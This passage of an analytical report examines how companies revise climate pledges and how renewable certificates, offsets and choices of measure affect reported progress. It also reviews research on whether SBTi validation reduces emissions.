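Some revisions make a pledge more honest. John Lang, who helps lead the Net Zero Tracker, argued in its 2024 article that many companies were withdrawing claims of carbon neutrality that they could not support. Companies often base such claims on carbon credits they buy to offset their emissions. Lang didn't name any of the companies, so it is hard to judge how common this was. But according to Zawya, HSBC similarly said it delayed its net-zero date because keeping the 2030 date would have meant relying heavily on offsets for its supply chain.

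That argument is weaker for the rest of HSBC's pledge. The bank said it was on track to cut emissions from its own operations by more than 90% by 2030. It could have kept the 2030 date for those emissions and delayed only the supply chain target.

Other corrections concern the data. HSBC used to combine steel and aluminium in one target, although making a tonne of aluminium emits 14.8 tonnes of greenhouse gases on average, compared with 1.92 for steel. If a bank that financed only steel moved 5% of that portfolio into aluminium, its average emissions per tonne would rise by about a third without any client emitting more per tonne. HSBC has very little exposure to aluminium, so removing it from the target was a reasonable way to make the figures more stable.

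The right correction is not always obvious. In 2025, eBay calculated its transport emissions with updated emission factors (standard estimates of the emissions from a given activity), which put it off track for its 2030 target. According to Tonello, eBay later went back to the old factors, explaining in a footnote that this would make the figures comparable with earlier years. Both choices are defensible, but readers would have learned more if the report had shown both results.

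Tonello divides changes to targets into three types:

- A technical recalibration changes how the company counts, for example its baseline or emission factors, but preserves the ambition.
- A feasibility reset changes the level, scope or date because the original assumptions no longer hold.
- A strategic retreat lowers the ambition, removes a target or gives climate work less priority, without a credible replacement plan.

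UBS's ten-year delay is a feasibility reset, although its reasons sound technical: it had acquired Credit Suisse, and with it many more buildings, and new European rules defined net zero more strictly. A purely technical recalibration would have added the buildings to the baseline and kept the 2025 date. The delay is not a retreat, because UBS set a detailed replacement target of a 57% cut by 2030 and at least 90% by 2035, with carbon removals allowed only for the rest.

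The new baseline makes early progress easier. UBS chose 2023, the year of the takeover, so any duplicate offices it closes afterwards count as progress. Emissions fell by 35% in the first year, which UBS attributed mainly to consolidating its property and buying more renewable electricity. According to ESG Today's *UBS Pushes Back Net Zero Target by 10 Years*, UBS also withdrew a target to align 20% of the assets it manages with net zero by 2030, and said it was reviewing that goal. Unless the review produces a replacement, this part of the change weakens UBS's climate commitments.

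Wells Fargo removed its targets for financed emissions rather than setting a later date or a lower level. That makes the change a strategic retreat under Tonello's definition, even if the bank's explanation is accurate. The explanation sounds like a feasibility reset, because the bank said its targets had depended on changes in public policy, consumer behaviour and technology, many of which had not happened.

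In both cases, the company's explanation suggested a milder type of change than the one it made. What replaced the old target is a better guide to the type of change than the explanation is.

### How an outsider can detect a revision

Outsiders can find most revisions by comparing documents, if they still have the old ones. Shell's 2024 changes illustrate the method's four steps. It works for any pledge that exists in several versions, including AI developers' safety frameworks.

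The first step is to archive every version of the pledge by saving dated copies of the original announcement, each yearly report and the relevant web pages. The web pages matter most because companies can overwrite them. HSBC's current page on its operations, for example, would not lead a reader to the 2030 date.

The second step is to compare the pledge part by part. Shell's target concerns the emissions from each unit of energy it sells:

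| Part | Old version | Version of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Net carbon intensity | Net carbon intensity |
| Baseline | 2016 | 2016 |
| Cut by 2030 | 20% | 15–20% |
| Cut by 2035 | 45% | No target |
| Cut by 2050 | 100% | 100% |

The missing 2035 target is easy to spot when laid out like this, but much harder to notice when reading only the new report, because a plan with targets for 2030 and 2050 looks normal.

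The third step is to recompute the old target with the latest data. Shell had cut its carbon intensity by 6.3% in the seven years to 2023, or 0.9 percentage points a year. Reaching 20% by 2030 would have taken another 13.7 points, or about 2 points a year, more than double its previous pace. Reaching 15% takes another 8.7 points, or about 1.2 a year. The revision reduced the remaining cut by more than a third.

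If the old deadline has passed, the calculation is simpler. UBS originally promised to reach net zero in 2025. Its *Sustainability Report 2025* puts that year's emissions at 48% below the 2023 baseline of 46,278 tonnes, or about 24,000 tonnes. UBS made the promise before it took over Credit Suisse, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but the combined bank was still far from net zero by the definition it now uses, which allows at most 10% of emissions to remain.

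The fourth step is to classify the direction of the change and the reason for it. Both of Shell's changes weakened the pledge. Shell said it lowered the 2030 target because it had decided to expand its electricity business more slowly, focusing on profit over volume. That is a feasibility reset, although Shell caused it by changing its own plans. For 2035, Shell cited uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition and offered no new figure, so that change was a strategic retreat.

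On the same day, Shell announced a new goal to cut customers' emissions from its oil products by 15–20% between 2021 and 2030. This goal does not replace the 2035 target, because it uses a different metric and ends five years earlier. Those emissions had also already fallen 9% by 2023, from 569 million to 517 million tonnes, so Shell was more than halfway to the 15% minimum when it announced the goal.

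Companies could make most of this detective work unnecessary. Tatlow recommends five practices, which would not stop a company from weakening a pledge but would make it easier to see when one had:

1. Put a one-page summary at the front of each sustainability report, with the main features of the targets and any material changes since the last report.
2. Explain in plain language what has changed and why.
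3. Use the same terms for revisions every year, so that readers don't have to work out whether "replaced", "revisited" and "adjusted" mean the same thing.
4. Keep earlier versions of targets publicly available.
5. Give changes as much visibility as the original announcement.

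## Can a target be met on paper while little changes?

A company can improve its grade without changing its pledge by choosing how to measure the result. This choice matters most for electricity, because a company can lower its reported emissions by buying certificates, and many of those purchases probably cut no emissions.

### One company, four measures

Suppose an invented food company, Alder Foods, promised five years ago to cut its emissions by 20%. It has grown quickly since then:

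| | Baseline year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Scope 1 emissions | 40,000 tonnes | 44,000 tonnes |
| Electricity use | 100,000 MWh | 130,000 MWh |
| Average grid emissions per MWh | 0.50 tonnes | 0.45 tonnes |
| Electricity matched with certificates | None | 78,000 MWh |

Whether Alder kept its promise depends on the measure:

| Measure | Baseline year | This year | Change | 20% cut? |
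|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute emissions (scope 1 plus location-based scope 2) | 90,000 tonnes | 102,500 tonnes | +14% | Missed |
| The same emissions per $1 million of revenue | 90 tonnes | 68 tonnes | −24% | Met |
| Location-based scope 2 | 50,000 tonnes | 58,500 tonnes | +17% | Missed |
| Market-based scope 2 | 50,000 tonnes | 23,400 tonnes | −53% | Met |

The location-based figure multiplies all 130,000 MWh by the grid average. The market-based figure counts the 78,000 MWh covered by certificates as zero-emission and applies the grid average only to the other 52,000. Even with an "absolute" target, whether Alder passes depends on which figure it uses. If it adds its scope 1 emissions to the market-based figure instead, its total is 67,400 tonnes, a 25% cut, which meets its target.

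Intensity measures can be fair to a growing company. If Alder took customers from a rival with dirtier factories, total emissions across the two companies may have fallen. But revenue also rises with prices. A company that raised its prices by 25% and changed nothing else would cut its emissions per dollar by 20%. Dividing emissions by tonnes of food produced would avoid that problem.

The S&P 500 figures given earlier show the same gap between the two scope 2 measures. The median fall was about 59% by the market-based measure but only 39% by the location-based one. Some companies, including NVIDIA and T-Mobile, reported zero market-based emissions in 2025 despite substantial location-based emissions, according to Tonello. Current rules require companies with electricity contracts or certificates to report both figures, so outsiders can often compare them, but each company chooses which figure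 its target uses.

### What a renewable energy certificate buys

A generator receives one renewable energy certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it feeds into the grid, and can sell the certificate to a company anywhere in the same certificate market. The buyer then reports zero emissions for one megawatt-hour of its own use. Nobody can trace electricity through a grid, so the certificate only determines who may claim to have used the renewable electricity. The purchase lowers total emissions only if it leads someone to generate more renewable electricity than they otherwise would.

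Renewable electricity certificates seem to rarely lead to new generation, so a company can use them to meet a target on paper while little changes. Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues, who study corporate carbon accounting, say that certificate prices are generally too low and uncertain to influence investment. For example, a company on a coal-heavy European grid can buy cheap certificates from an old Norwegian hydroelectric dam that would have produced the same power anyway. Power purchase agreements are more promising. In these contracts, a company agrees to buy electricity and certificates from a particular generator for ten years or more, and the guaranteed income can help the developer borrow money to build it.

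*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022) examined 115 companies whose targets SBTi had approved. Between 2015 and 2019, the companies reported a combined 31% cut in emissions from purchased energy, but two-thirds of that cut came from certificates that probably had no effect on actual emissions. Without the certificates, the cut was about 10%, or 2.5% a year, less than the minimum of 4.2% a year that SBTi required for a 1.5°C target. Most of that 10% came from cleaner grids, and the companies' own electricity use rose.

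The 10% estimate depends on the researchers' decision to count only certificates from power purchase agreements as effective. Some of the rejected certificates may have helped a little, and developers would have built some of the contracted wind and solar farms anyway. The researchers also projected that 42% of the scope 2 cuts companies had pledged would not be real, according to Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*. SBTi replied that it knew of the concern, but that the best solution was to revise the accounting rules for everyone.

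A later study, Bjørn, Lund and Brander's *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (2025), recalculated the emissions of 206 companies under stricter rules, accepting only certificates from newer, nearby facilities under power purchase agreements. The combined cut in scope 2 emissions fell from 21% to 17%, a much smaller correction than in the first study, but the share of companies behind on their climate targets rose from 28% to 50%. Many companies must therefore have been only slightly ahead of schedule, and only because of certificates that the stricter rules exclude. A few companies would have looked better under the stricter rules because they had been replacing weak certificates with stronger ones.

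### The dispute over hourly matching

Companies can currently match their electricity use with certificates over a whole year. The environmental group NRDC noted in *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting* that a company could claim that Texas solar power runs its Pennsylvania factory at night.

A data centre could use 10 MWh every hour, or 240 MWh a day, and buy certificates from a solar farm that produces 30 MWh an hour for eight hours a day, also 240 MWh. Its electricity would count as 100% renewable if use and generation were matched over the year. If they were matched by the hour, only 10 of the 30 MWh would count in each sunny hour, so the share would be 33%. For the other 16 hours, the data centre would run on whatever else supplies the grid.

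*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) says that several large AI data centre operators have reported 100% annual matching, one of them since 2017. Google researchers wrote in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) that a company that matches all its annual electricity use with wind or solar power may still rely on carbon-emitting grid electricity for over half its demand. Google has a stake in this argument because it has tracked its clean energy by the hour for years.

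In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed that large companies match certificates to their use hour by hour, and that all certificates come from places that could plausibly deliver power to the buyer. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) shows how respondents rated the hourly rule:

| Respondents | Number | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
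| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Non-profit groups | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academics and researchers | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| All, including others | 909 | 22% | 70% |

The respondents chose to take part, and many had something to gain or lose. Companies that rely on annual matching could have to report higher emissions under hourly accounting, while software providers could sell the tools for it. Academics and non-profit groups, which mostly have less money at stake, were almost evenly divided.

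Supporters of annual matching argue that simple rules attract more buyers and therefore more money for renewable energy. *A proposed clean-energy rule could shake up corporate America—and your portfolio* (Feibus, 2026) credits the incentives under the current rules with helping to bring about more than 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity in the United States. More than 60 companies, including Apple, Amazon and General Motors, asked for some of the stricter rules to be optional (Insurance Journal, 2026). They argue, among other things, that companies can now pool demand from sites across a wide area to support one new project, and that local matching would make this harder.

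Local matching could also send money to places where it would prevent fewer emissions. A study commissioned by Meta, which Feibus describes, found that the rules would encourage the company to invest in California, where the grid already has more solar power each spring than it can use. They would discourage investment in the grid serving much of the Midwest, where coal still generates 30% of the electricity. Meta has an interest in the result, but the reasoning is sound, because a new solar farm usually prevents more emissions where it replaces coal than where it adds to a surplus.

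Supporters of hourly matching accept that it would make zero scope 2 emissions harder to reach. An open letter published by the Clean Air Task Force (CATF, 2026), an environmental group, calls this "a strength rather than a defect", partly because it would make companies' reported progress more credible. Unlike annual matching, hourly matching also gives companies a reason to pay for batteries and for clean power generated at night.

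The best evidence for hourly matching comes from models of plants that make hydrogen from electricity. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) summarises a review which found that hourly matching significantly reduced emissions across the studies. Annual matching could not guarantee lower emissions, because buyers might pay for projects that developers would have built anyway. But another study found that annual matching could also avoid large increases in emissions on some grids if the plant could adjust when it ran. These plants add a lot of new demand, so the results probably apply better to new data centres than to existing offices.

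The evidence for annual matching is weaker. The 100 gigawatts may include many projects that developers would have built without the certificates, and nobody in the dispute seems to have a good estimate of how many. Still, the Meta example shows that hourly matching can make a company's claim more accurate without directing its money to where it would cut the most emissions.

Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that Gavin McCormick, co-founder of the non-profit WattTime, prefers a third approach, choosing "cheap but more impactful options". One way to find them is to estimate the emissions that each purchase prevents, wherever it takes place. This comes closest to measuring a pledge's effect on emissions, but it would be harder to check in a self-graded pledge because the estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the purchase. An outsider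 can check hourly matching against meter readings.

The GHG Protocol has not settled the dispute. In July 2026, most members of its standards board supported developing two market-based measures, each allowing different claims, according to the board's minutes (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). The organisation plans another consultation in 2027 and a final standard in late 2028. SBTi has made hourly matching optional for now, but large electricity users must disclose how much of their use they match by the hour.

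Until then, GHG Protocol advises companies that want to start early to report their physical emissions, their market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately, without subtracting one from another. If the rules change before a target's deadline, a company could miss the target without emitting more, or meet it only because it kept the old method. The separate figures would show outsiders which had happened.

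### Offsets, baselines and missing emissions

An offset, or carbon credit, represents a tonne of greenhouse gas that someone else avoided emitting or removed from the atmosphere. Certificates change a company's market-based emissions figure, whereas the company subtracts offsets after calculating its emissions total. Alder could buy 102,500 credits and call itself carbon neutral in a year when its emissions were 14% above the baseline. Whether the credits did any good depends on what would have happened without the projects they funded, which nobody can observe directly. SBTi does not let companies use offsets to meet their targets (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026, *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*), but a company that writes its own pledge can allow them.

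Selling part of the business can have a similar effect. Suppose Alder sells a factory that emitted 31,000 tonnes in both years. Alder's location-based total this year falls to 71,500 tonnes, 21% below the original baseline, so it meets its target. The factory emits as much as before under its new owner. If Alder recalculates the baseline without the factory, the baseline falls to 59,000 tonnes, and Alder's emissions have risen by 21%.

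A company therefore sometimes has to change its baseline to make a fair comparison. But it can also recalculate in its own favour, for instance by adjusting the baseline after it buys a factory but not after it sells one. Tonello recommends that companies reconcile the old figures with the new ones. With both sets of figures, a reader could see how much of Alder's 21% cut came from the sale.

Alder could also keep selling the same food but pay another company to make it. The factory's emissions would then move into Alder's scope 3, and a pledge that covers only scopes 1 and 2 would no longer count them. This gap is common in the S&P 500, where Tonello found that 82% of companies report scope 3 emissions but 33% have set a specific target for cutting them.

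Companies have good reasons to treat scope 3 emissions separately, since they control these emissions less and often have to estimate them. Two companies in the same sector with similar operations can report different totals, according to Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026). A reported increase may also mean only that a company has started counting more of its suppliers. But leaving scope 3 out of a target can exclude most of a company's emissions. A company can avoid this by setting a separate scope 3 target and stating how uncertain the data are.

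### Activity goals and result goals

Buying certificates is an activity, and cutting emissions is the result it is supposed to produce. The market-based measure treats the activity as if it were the result. Many other pledges make the same substitution more openly:

| Activity goal | Intended result | How a company could meet the goal without the result |
|---|---|---|
| Buy certificates for all electricity | Lower emissions from power generation | The certificates come from old dams |
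| Persuade suppliers to set climate targets | Lower emissions from suppliers | The suppliers miss their targets |
| Begin a recycling project | Less waste sent to landfill | The project closes after a small trial |
| Publish a report on water use | Less water used in dry areas | The report shows that use has risen |

Walmart announced that it had beaten its renewable electricity target but left out the emissions target it had missed. A renewable electricity target is closer to an activity goal than an emissions target is, because a company can make much of the progress by signing contracts. Three-quarters of the 100 largest US companies had a renewable electricity target in 2025.

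Activity goals have the advantage that a company largely controls whether it finishes a report or starts a project, and an outsider can often check this within months. Results also depend on luck and on other people. The 115 companies in the 2022 certificate study got most of their real 10% emissions cut from cleaner grids, so a company could have met a modest result goal while doing very little itself.

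An activity goal is therefore most useful when there is independent evidence that the activity usually produces the result. That evidence is fairly good for power purchase agreements and poor for standalone certificates. Hans and Mooldijk know of little evidence either way for targets to bring suppliers or customers into line with climate goals. A company can partly make up for weak or missing evidence by also reporting the result, even if it promises only the activity. For example, if Alder pledges to buy certificates for all its electricity, it can publish its location-based emissions next to the number of certificates it bought.

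## Does outside validation of a target change what a company does?

Alder Foods could pick whichever measure suited it because nobody outside the company had to approve its target. Validation takes away some of that freedom. Companies with validated targets tend to cut emissions faster than others, but much of the difference seems to exist before they join a validation program. Studies that try to isolate the effect of validation find anything from no clear change to a modest improvement.

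### How SBTi validates a target

A company joins SBTi by signing a letter promising to set a target in line with climate science. It then has 24 months to develop and submit the target, according to *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021). SBTi checks whether the target covers enough of the company's emissions and cuts them fast enough, and if so, approves and publishes it.

Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) point out in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* that approval has traditionally covered the target, not how the company would reach it. A company could also get credit for cuts it had already made. When Pfizer joined in 2015, SBTi approved its target to cut scope 1 and 2 emissions by 20% between 2012 and 2020, so three of the eight years had already passed.

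The letter only commits a company to setting a target later, and many companies have broken that commitment. SBTi used to delete overdue commitments from its public list without comment, so a company could get publicity for joining and later disappear from the list with little risk that anyone would notice. Since 2023, SBTi has marked overdue commitments as removed instead.

In March 2024, 239 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart, lost their net-zero commitments in this way because they had failed to submit a long-term net-zero target in time, not because they had missed an emissions target. Under Version 1 of SBTi's net-zero standard, long-term targets had to cover 90% of emissions across all three scopes, according to Hans and Mooldijk. That rule is demanding for a company like Walmart, whose suppliers and customers produce about 98% of its total emissions.

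Losing the commitment did not stop these companies from making other pledges. Microsoft still reports against its promise to be carbon negative by 2030, which never depended on SBTi. SBTi approved a new near-term target for Walmart in 2026.

SBTi has kept growing despite the removals. Just over 1,000 companies had joined by 2020. The number with validated targets passed 10,000 in January 2026 (SBTi, 2026) and was above 11,000 by June, according to SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here* (2026).

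### Would these companies have improved anyway?

ESG Post's *Science-based targets strengthen business performance and climate impact* describes an SBTi report in which 86% of participating companies said they had cut emissions faster after adopting their targets. But the companies were judging themselves, and their answers can't show what they would have done without a target.

Raw emissions figures have the same problem. *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) covers more than 22,000 listed companies. Carbon footprints rose by about 6% a year on average across the full sample but fell by about 4% a year at companies with SBTi-approved targets. Validation probably didn't cause the whole gap of 10 percentage points, since that would make it one of the most effective climate measures ever tried.

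It almost certainly didn't, because companies choose whether to join. Those that join differ from the rest in ways that also affect their emissions, a problem researchers call selection. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies making climate commitments tended to have lower emissions to begin with. Dietz and Hastreiter found a similar pattern for net-zero targets when they counted how many of 13 climate management practices each company followed. Within a sector, each extra practice a company already had was associated with a 2.7 percentage point higher chance of adopting a net-zero target in the next year.

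Some companies may have joined SBTi to advertise work they had already finished. Sun and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Giesekam and others, who noted that companies achieved many science-based targets in the same year that SBTi approved them, so those targets can't have required much new effort.

Most of the studies below deal with selection through a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period. The following figures are invented:

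| | Average emissions at validation | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 80,000 tonnes | 68,000 tonnes | −15% |
| Companies that did not | 200,000 tonnes | 180,000 tonnes | −10% |

The companies with validated targets emitted far less than the others at the end, but they also did at the start. They cut their emissions by 15%, while the others cut theirs by 10%, perhaps because the grid became cleaner. The difference gives an estimated effect of 5 percentage points from validation.

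This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without validation. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups changed at the same rate in earlier years. If the joining companies had also cut their emissions by 14% in the three years before validation, while the others cut theirs by 10%, then 4 of the 5 points probably reflect a difference that existed before validation.

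Researchers can also use matching, which means comparing each joining company with others that looked similar beforehand. In Dietz and Hastreiter's data, companies that adopted net-zero targets averaged 1.84 on a score of climate management, against 1.21 for those that did not. After matching, the averages were 1.75 and 1.73. But matching can't account for differences nobody measured. If a new chief executive decides to take climate change seriously, the company may both join SBTi and cut its emissions, and researchers will attribute the whole cut to SBTi.

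### Do companies cut more after joining?

Bolton and Kacperczyk used data on listed companies from 2005 to 2019, including 455 that had joined SBTi. They compared companies' emissions in the four years before a commitment with the four years after it, and found a significant fall. The fall was larger for companies that reported targets to CDP than for those that joined SBTi, even though CDP does not require targets to match any climate goal. This does not fit well with the idea that strict validation leads companies to cut emissions more. However, SBTi only began admitting companies in 2014, so most members had little time to show results before the data ended.

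The researchers also looked at the total emissions of all listed companies, with or without a commitment. The rise in commitments had made little difference to the total, partly because the companies with the most to cut were the least likely to make one. They kept this conclusion in the version published in 2025.

Sun and colleagues studied more than 700 companies, using matching and difference-in-differences, and found that adopting a science-based target had no consistent effect on carbon performance across all adopters. A small share of the early adopters improved their performance four to five years after adopting. Most adopters had adopted their targets in 2020 or 2021, which the researchers considered too recent for a firm conclusion.

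The researchers also asked which companies benefit most. High emitters might benefit more because they have more easy cuts available, or low emitters might because they have more of the necessary skills. Comparing the best and worst 10% of companies in each industry showed no difference. When the groups were widened to 20% or 25%, the best performers cut their emissions faster after adopting a target, but the worst did not improve. Validation may therefore help most at companies that already know how to cut emissions, which are not the ones where the largest cuts are needed.

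Sun and colleagues found that companies' overall scores on other environmental and social work did not change after they adopted carbon targets. This result favors SBTi, since critics had worried that tough carbon targets would draw money and attention away from that work.

### Which emissions fall?

Schüder and colleagues measured each scope separately. They matched companies within a sample of 3,113 listed firms in Europe, North America and Asia, using data from 2015 to 2024, and followed those that joined SBTi for up to four years. Scope 1 emissions improved, and so did market-based scope 2 emissions, which account for the renewable electricity certificates a company buys. The researchers found no measurable effect on location-based scope 2 or on scope 3. A second, difference-in-differences analysis supported these results.

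The scope 1 result is the most encouraging, because a company usually has to change something physical to burn less fuel. The scope 2 result is harder to interpret. Companies that had cut their electricity use substantially should have improved by both measures. An improvement in the market-based figure alone suggests the companies mainly changed what they bought. It isn't clear from the figures whether they signed power purchase agreements or just bought cheap certificates.

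The scope 3 result is the least certain because 96% of the scope 3 figures in Coqueret and colleagues' sample were estimates from data providers' models rather than figures from the companies. A model based on a company's sector and revenue would miss most of what the company achieved with its suppliers.

### What if something outside the company pushes it to join?

Coqueret and colleagues tried to avoid the selection problem by finding companies that joined because of outside pressure. In 2018, CDP and ICLEI, a network of local governments, launched a shared system through which cities, states and regions report on their climate work. Countries entered it in different years. The researchers argue that the system drew attention to climate action and so encouraged companies in those countries to join SBTi, but did not affect the companies' emissions in any other way. If they are right, any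 extra fall in emissions must have come from the companies that joined because of the system.

Their estimate has two parts. The reporting system raised the share of companies with science-based targets by 3.7 percentage points. It also lowered emissions per dollar of revenue by 0.047% a year, averaged over all the companies in those countries, including the many that didn't join. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect on each company that joined because of the system:

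0.047% ÷ 0.037 ≈ 1.27% a year

The researchers report 1.26%, using unrounded figures. They found no clear effect on total emissions. Their main estimate of that effect was almost exactly zero, and a second method gave a fall of 0.8% a year that could easily be due to chance.

This is the best evidence that SBTi causes companies to improve, but the method is fragile because dividing by 0.037 multiplies any error by 27. If the reporting system had also lowered emissions per dollar by 0.02% a year in some other way, for example by encouraging cities to adopt climate policies, the true effect of joining SBTi would be about 0.7% instead of 1.26%. The researchers found no sign that the system arrived at the same time as stricter national environmental policy, but such checks could easily miss an effect this small. The result also depends heavily on one year, because 88% of the affected companies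 were in countries that entered the system in 2018.

Coqueret and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Berg and others of companies with approved targets. The emissions cuts came mainly from companies that also had an outside firm check their carbon accounts. Checking the results may therefore matter more than approving the target, or companies that intend to cut their emissions may be more willing to pay for a check.

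### Do targets need validation to work?

Dietz and Hastreiter studied long-term net-zero targets whether or not anyone had validated them, so their study can't isolate the effect of validation. They found no large or immediate fall in emissions after companies announced their targets.

The main analysis used a matched group of 906 companies. Emissions seemed to fall most in the second and third years after adoption, but the margin of error always included zero. Another analysis used better data on about 200 of the largest companies in high-emitting industries such as steel and electricity, and measured emissions per unit of physical output instead of revenue. Emissions per unit fell significantly at companies that had adopted targets in 2021 and 2022, but not at earlier adopters. This group was too small for matching, so the fall could reflect which companies chose to adopt targets rather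 than the effect of the targets.

Companies without net-zero targets were also catching up on basic practices, such as publishing a climate policy or making a board member responsible for it. If validated targets raise expectations for a whole industry, companies that never have a target validated will improve too. Any difference-in-differences study would then understate the effect of validation, because validation has also improved the comparison group.

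### Why the studies disagree

The five studies look less contradictory side by side:

| Study | What the companies had done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bolton and Kacperczyk | Joined SBTi or reported a target to CDP | Emissions fell at these companies, with little effect on the total for all companies |
| Sun and colleagues | Adopted a science-based target | Some early adopters improved after four to five years, but there was no consistent overall effect |
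| Schüder and colleagues | Joined SBTi | Scope 1 and market-based scope 2 improved, but not location-based scope 2 or scope 3 |
| Coqueret and colleagues | Adopted a science-based target | Emissions per dollar of revenue fell by an extra 1.26% a year, with no clear effect on total emissions |
| Dietz and Hastreiter | Adopted any long-term net-zero target | Emissions probably fell slightly, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure |

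Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. Emissions per dollar can fall without a fall in total emissions, as in Alder's figures, so Coqueret and colleagues' two results are compatible. Dietz and Hastreiter added upstream scope 3 emissions to scopes 1 and 2. If Schüder and colleagues are right that SBTi has no effect on scope 3, including those emissions would hide some of the improvement in scopes 1 and 2.

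The studies also start measuring at different points. Bolton and Kacperczyk counted companies that had only signed the letter, some of which may never have submitted a target. Many of the other companies adopted their targets around 2020, when the pandemic disrupted everyone's emissions.

Small effects are also very hard to detect. Between 2019 and 2023, the change in emissions per dollar varied enormously among Dietz and Hastreiter's companies, with a standard deviation of 0.53 on a logarithmic scale. With about 450 companies in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly:

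1.96 × 0.53 × √(2 ÷ 450) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

An improvement of 1.26% a year adds up to only about 5% over those four years, so Dietz and Hastreiter could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Coqueret and colleagues found.

Together, the studies make a small effect plausible and a very large one unlikely. SBTi has required companies to cut emissions by at least 4.2% a year for a 1.5°C target. If validation cuts emissions by about 1% a year, and only per dollar of revenue, most of a company's cuts must have other causes, such as cleaner grids, government policy and plans it already had.

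### What Version 2.0 adds

SBTi used to validate a target when the company set it and again every five years, according to Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net Zero Standard Version 2.0 published*. Version 2.0 of its net-zero standard, published in June 2026, also requires an assessment at the end of each target's five-year cycle. Hans and Mooldijk, of the research group NewClimate Institute, note that this is the first time SBTi has checked companies' progress as well as their plans.

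The company has 12 months after the target period ends to complete the assessment, according to Beveridge & Diamond. Under the SBTi rules, it must report its emissions in all three scopes, the change since the baseline and anything that hindered its progress. Companies with at least 1,000 employees or €450 million in turnover, and many medium-sized ones in rich countries, must also pay for outside assurance of the data and calculations behind their results. SBTi can then display the results on its public dashboard.

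SBTi does not verify the emissions data itself. It relies on the company and on the assurance firm that the company hires.

Several other rules close gaps described earlier:

- **Old cuts:** Companies must normally use the most recent year with good data as their baseline, so Pfizer could no longer start its target three years in the past.
- **Sales of factories:** A company must recalculate its baseline if a sale or purchase changes the baseline emissions in any scope by 5% or more. Alder could not meet its target by selling a factory.
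- **Certificates:** A company can claim to have cut emissions only if its physical emissions fell, and these use the location-based figure for electricity. It can still use certificates to meet a target for low-carbon electricity.
- **Plans:** The board must approve a plan for meeting the targets, and larger companies must publish it within 15 months of validation.

These rules will take years to produce evidence. Companies can't use Version 2.0 until February 2027, and they can keep submitting targets under Version 1 until the end of that year. A company that sets a standard five-year target in early 2027 probably won't have its final assessment until about 2031.

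Version 2.0 also drops a requirement. A long-term net-zero target, which 239 companies had failed to submit by March 2024, is now optional.

### What happens when a company falls short?

Companies set SBTi targets on a "best-efforts basis", according to SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), a set of answers to common questions. A company that is behind must use every available means to cut emissions, report its progress each year and explain what is holding it back. If it does, it can stay in SBTi and set a new target even if it misses the old one. The answers give no minimum share of the target that a company must achieve. The same approach already applies to targets under Version 1.

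A good explanation does not turn a miss into a success, because the rules state that outside obstacles do not alter the assessment of progress. But the next target starts from the company's current emissions, so the company never has to make up for what it emitted above the old one. Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2025 and has to fall in a straight line to 10,000 tonnes by 2050. It makes no cuts for five years, then follows its new path exactly:

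| | Emissions in 2030 | Emissions in 2035 | Total from 2025 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the original path | 82,000 tonnes | 64,000 tonnes | 1.38 million tonnes |
| Makes no cuts until 2030, then starts a new path | 100,000 tonnes | 77,500 tonnes | 1.60 million tonnes |

The new path requires steeper cuts, of 4,500 tonnes a year instead of 3,600. Even so, if the company met its new 2035 target, it would emit 21% more that year than it first planned, and its total emissions by 2050 would be 16% higher. An outsider who looked only at the second target would conclude that the company had fully met its goal.

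Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard* reports that this tolerance is meant to encourage ambitious targets instead of cautious ones. Harsh penalties can make companies promise less. Companies can also miss targets because of things they don't control, such as government policy and the supply of clean technology. If SBTi expelled every company that fell behind, it would lose its influence over the ones that most need to improve.

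There is little evidence that companies need this protection, though the argument for it is reasonable. Among the targets that ended in 2020, ambitious ones were no more likely to fail than easy ones. Those companies chose their own level of ambition, though, so the result may not hold for companies that SBTi persuades to aim higher.

### Does flexibility make validation less useful?

Hans and Mooldijk are more concerned about how much choice companies have in setting their targets. For scope 3, a company can promise to cut its emissions, do more business with suppliers and customers that have climate plans, or change particular activities. Some companies may be able to leave out the emissions from customers' use of their products. Two similar companies could therefore both get SBTi approval for targets that an outsider can't compare.

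Hans and Mooldijk's main example is Shein, an ultra-fast-fashion company whose 2030 and 2050 targets SBTi validated as consistent with 1.5°C. That gave Shein the same status as H&M, although they see large differences in the quality of the two companies' climate strategies. The validation happened under Version 1, but they see little in the new rules to prevent a similar case.

A company's circumstances can justify some of this choice. A steelmaker may do better by scheduling when to replace its furnaces than by promising equal cuts every year, and SBTi says it designed the options for companies in different industries and countries. Hans and Mooldijk favour targets tailored to particular activities, such as the share of a carmaker's sales that are electric. But they object to letting companies choose among very different kinds of target, especially where there is little evidence that a given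 kind works.

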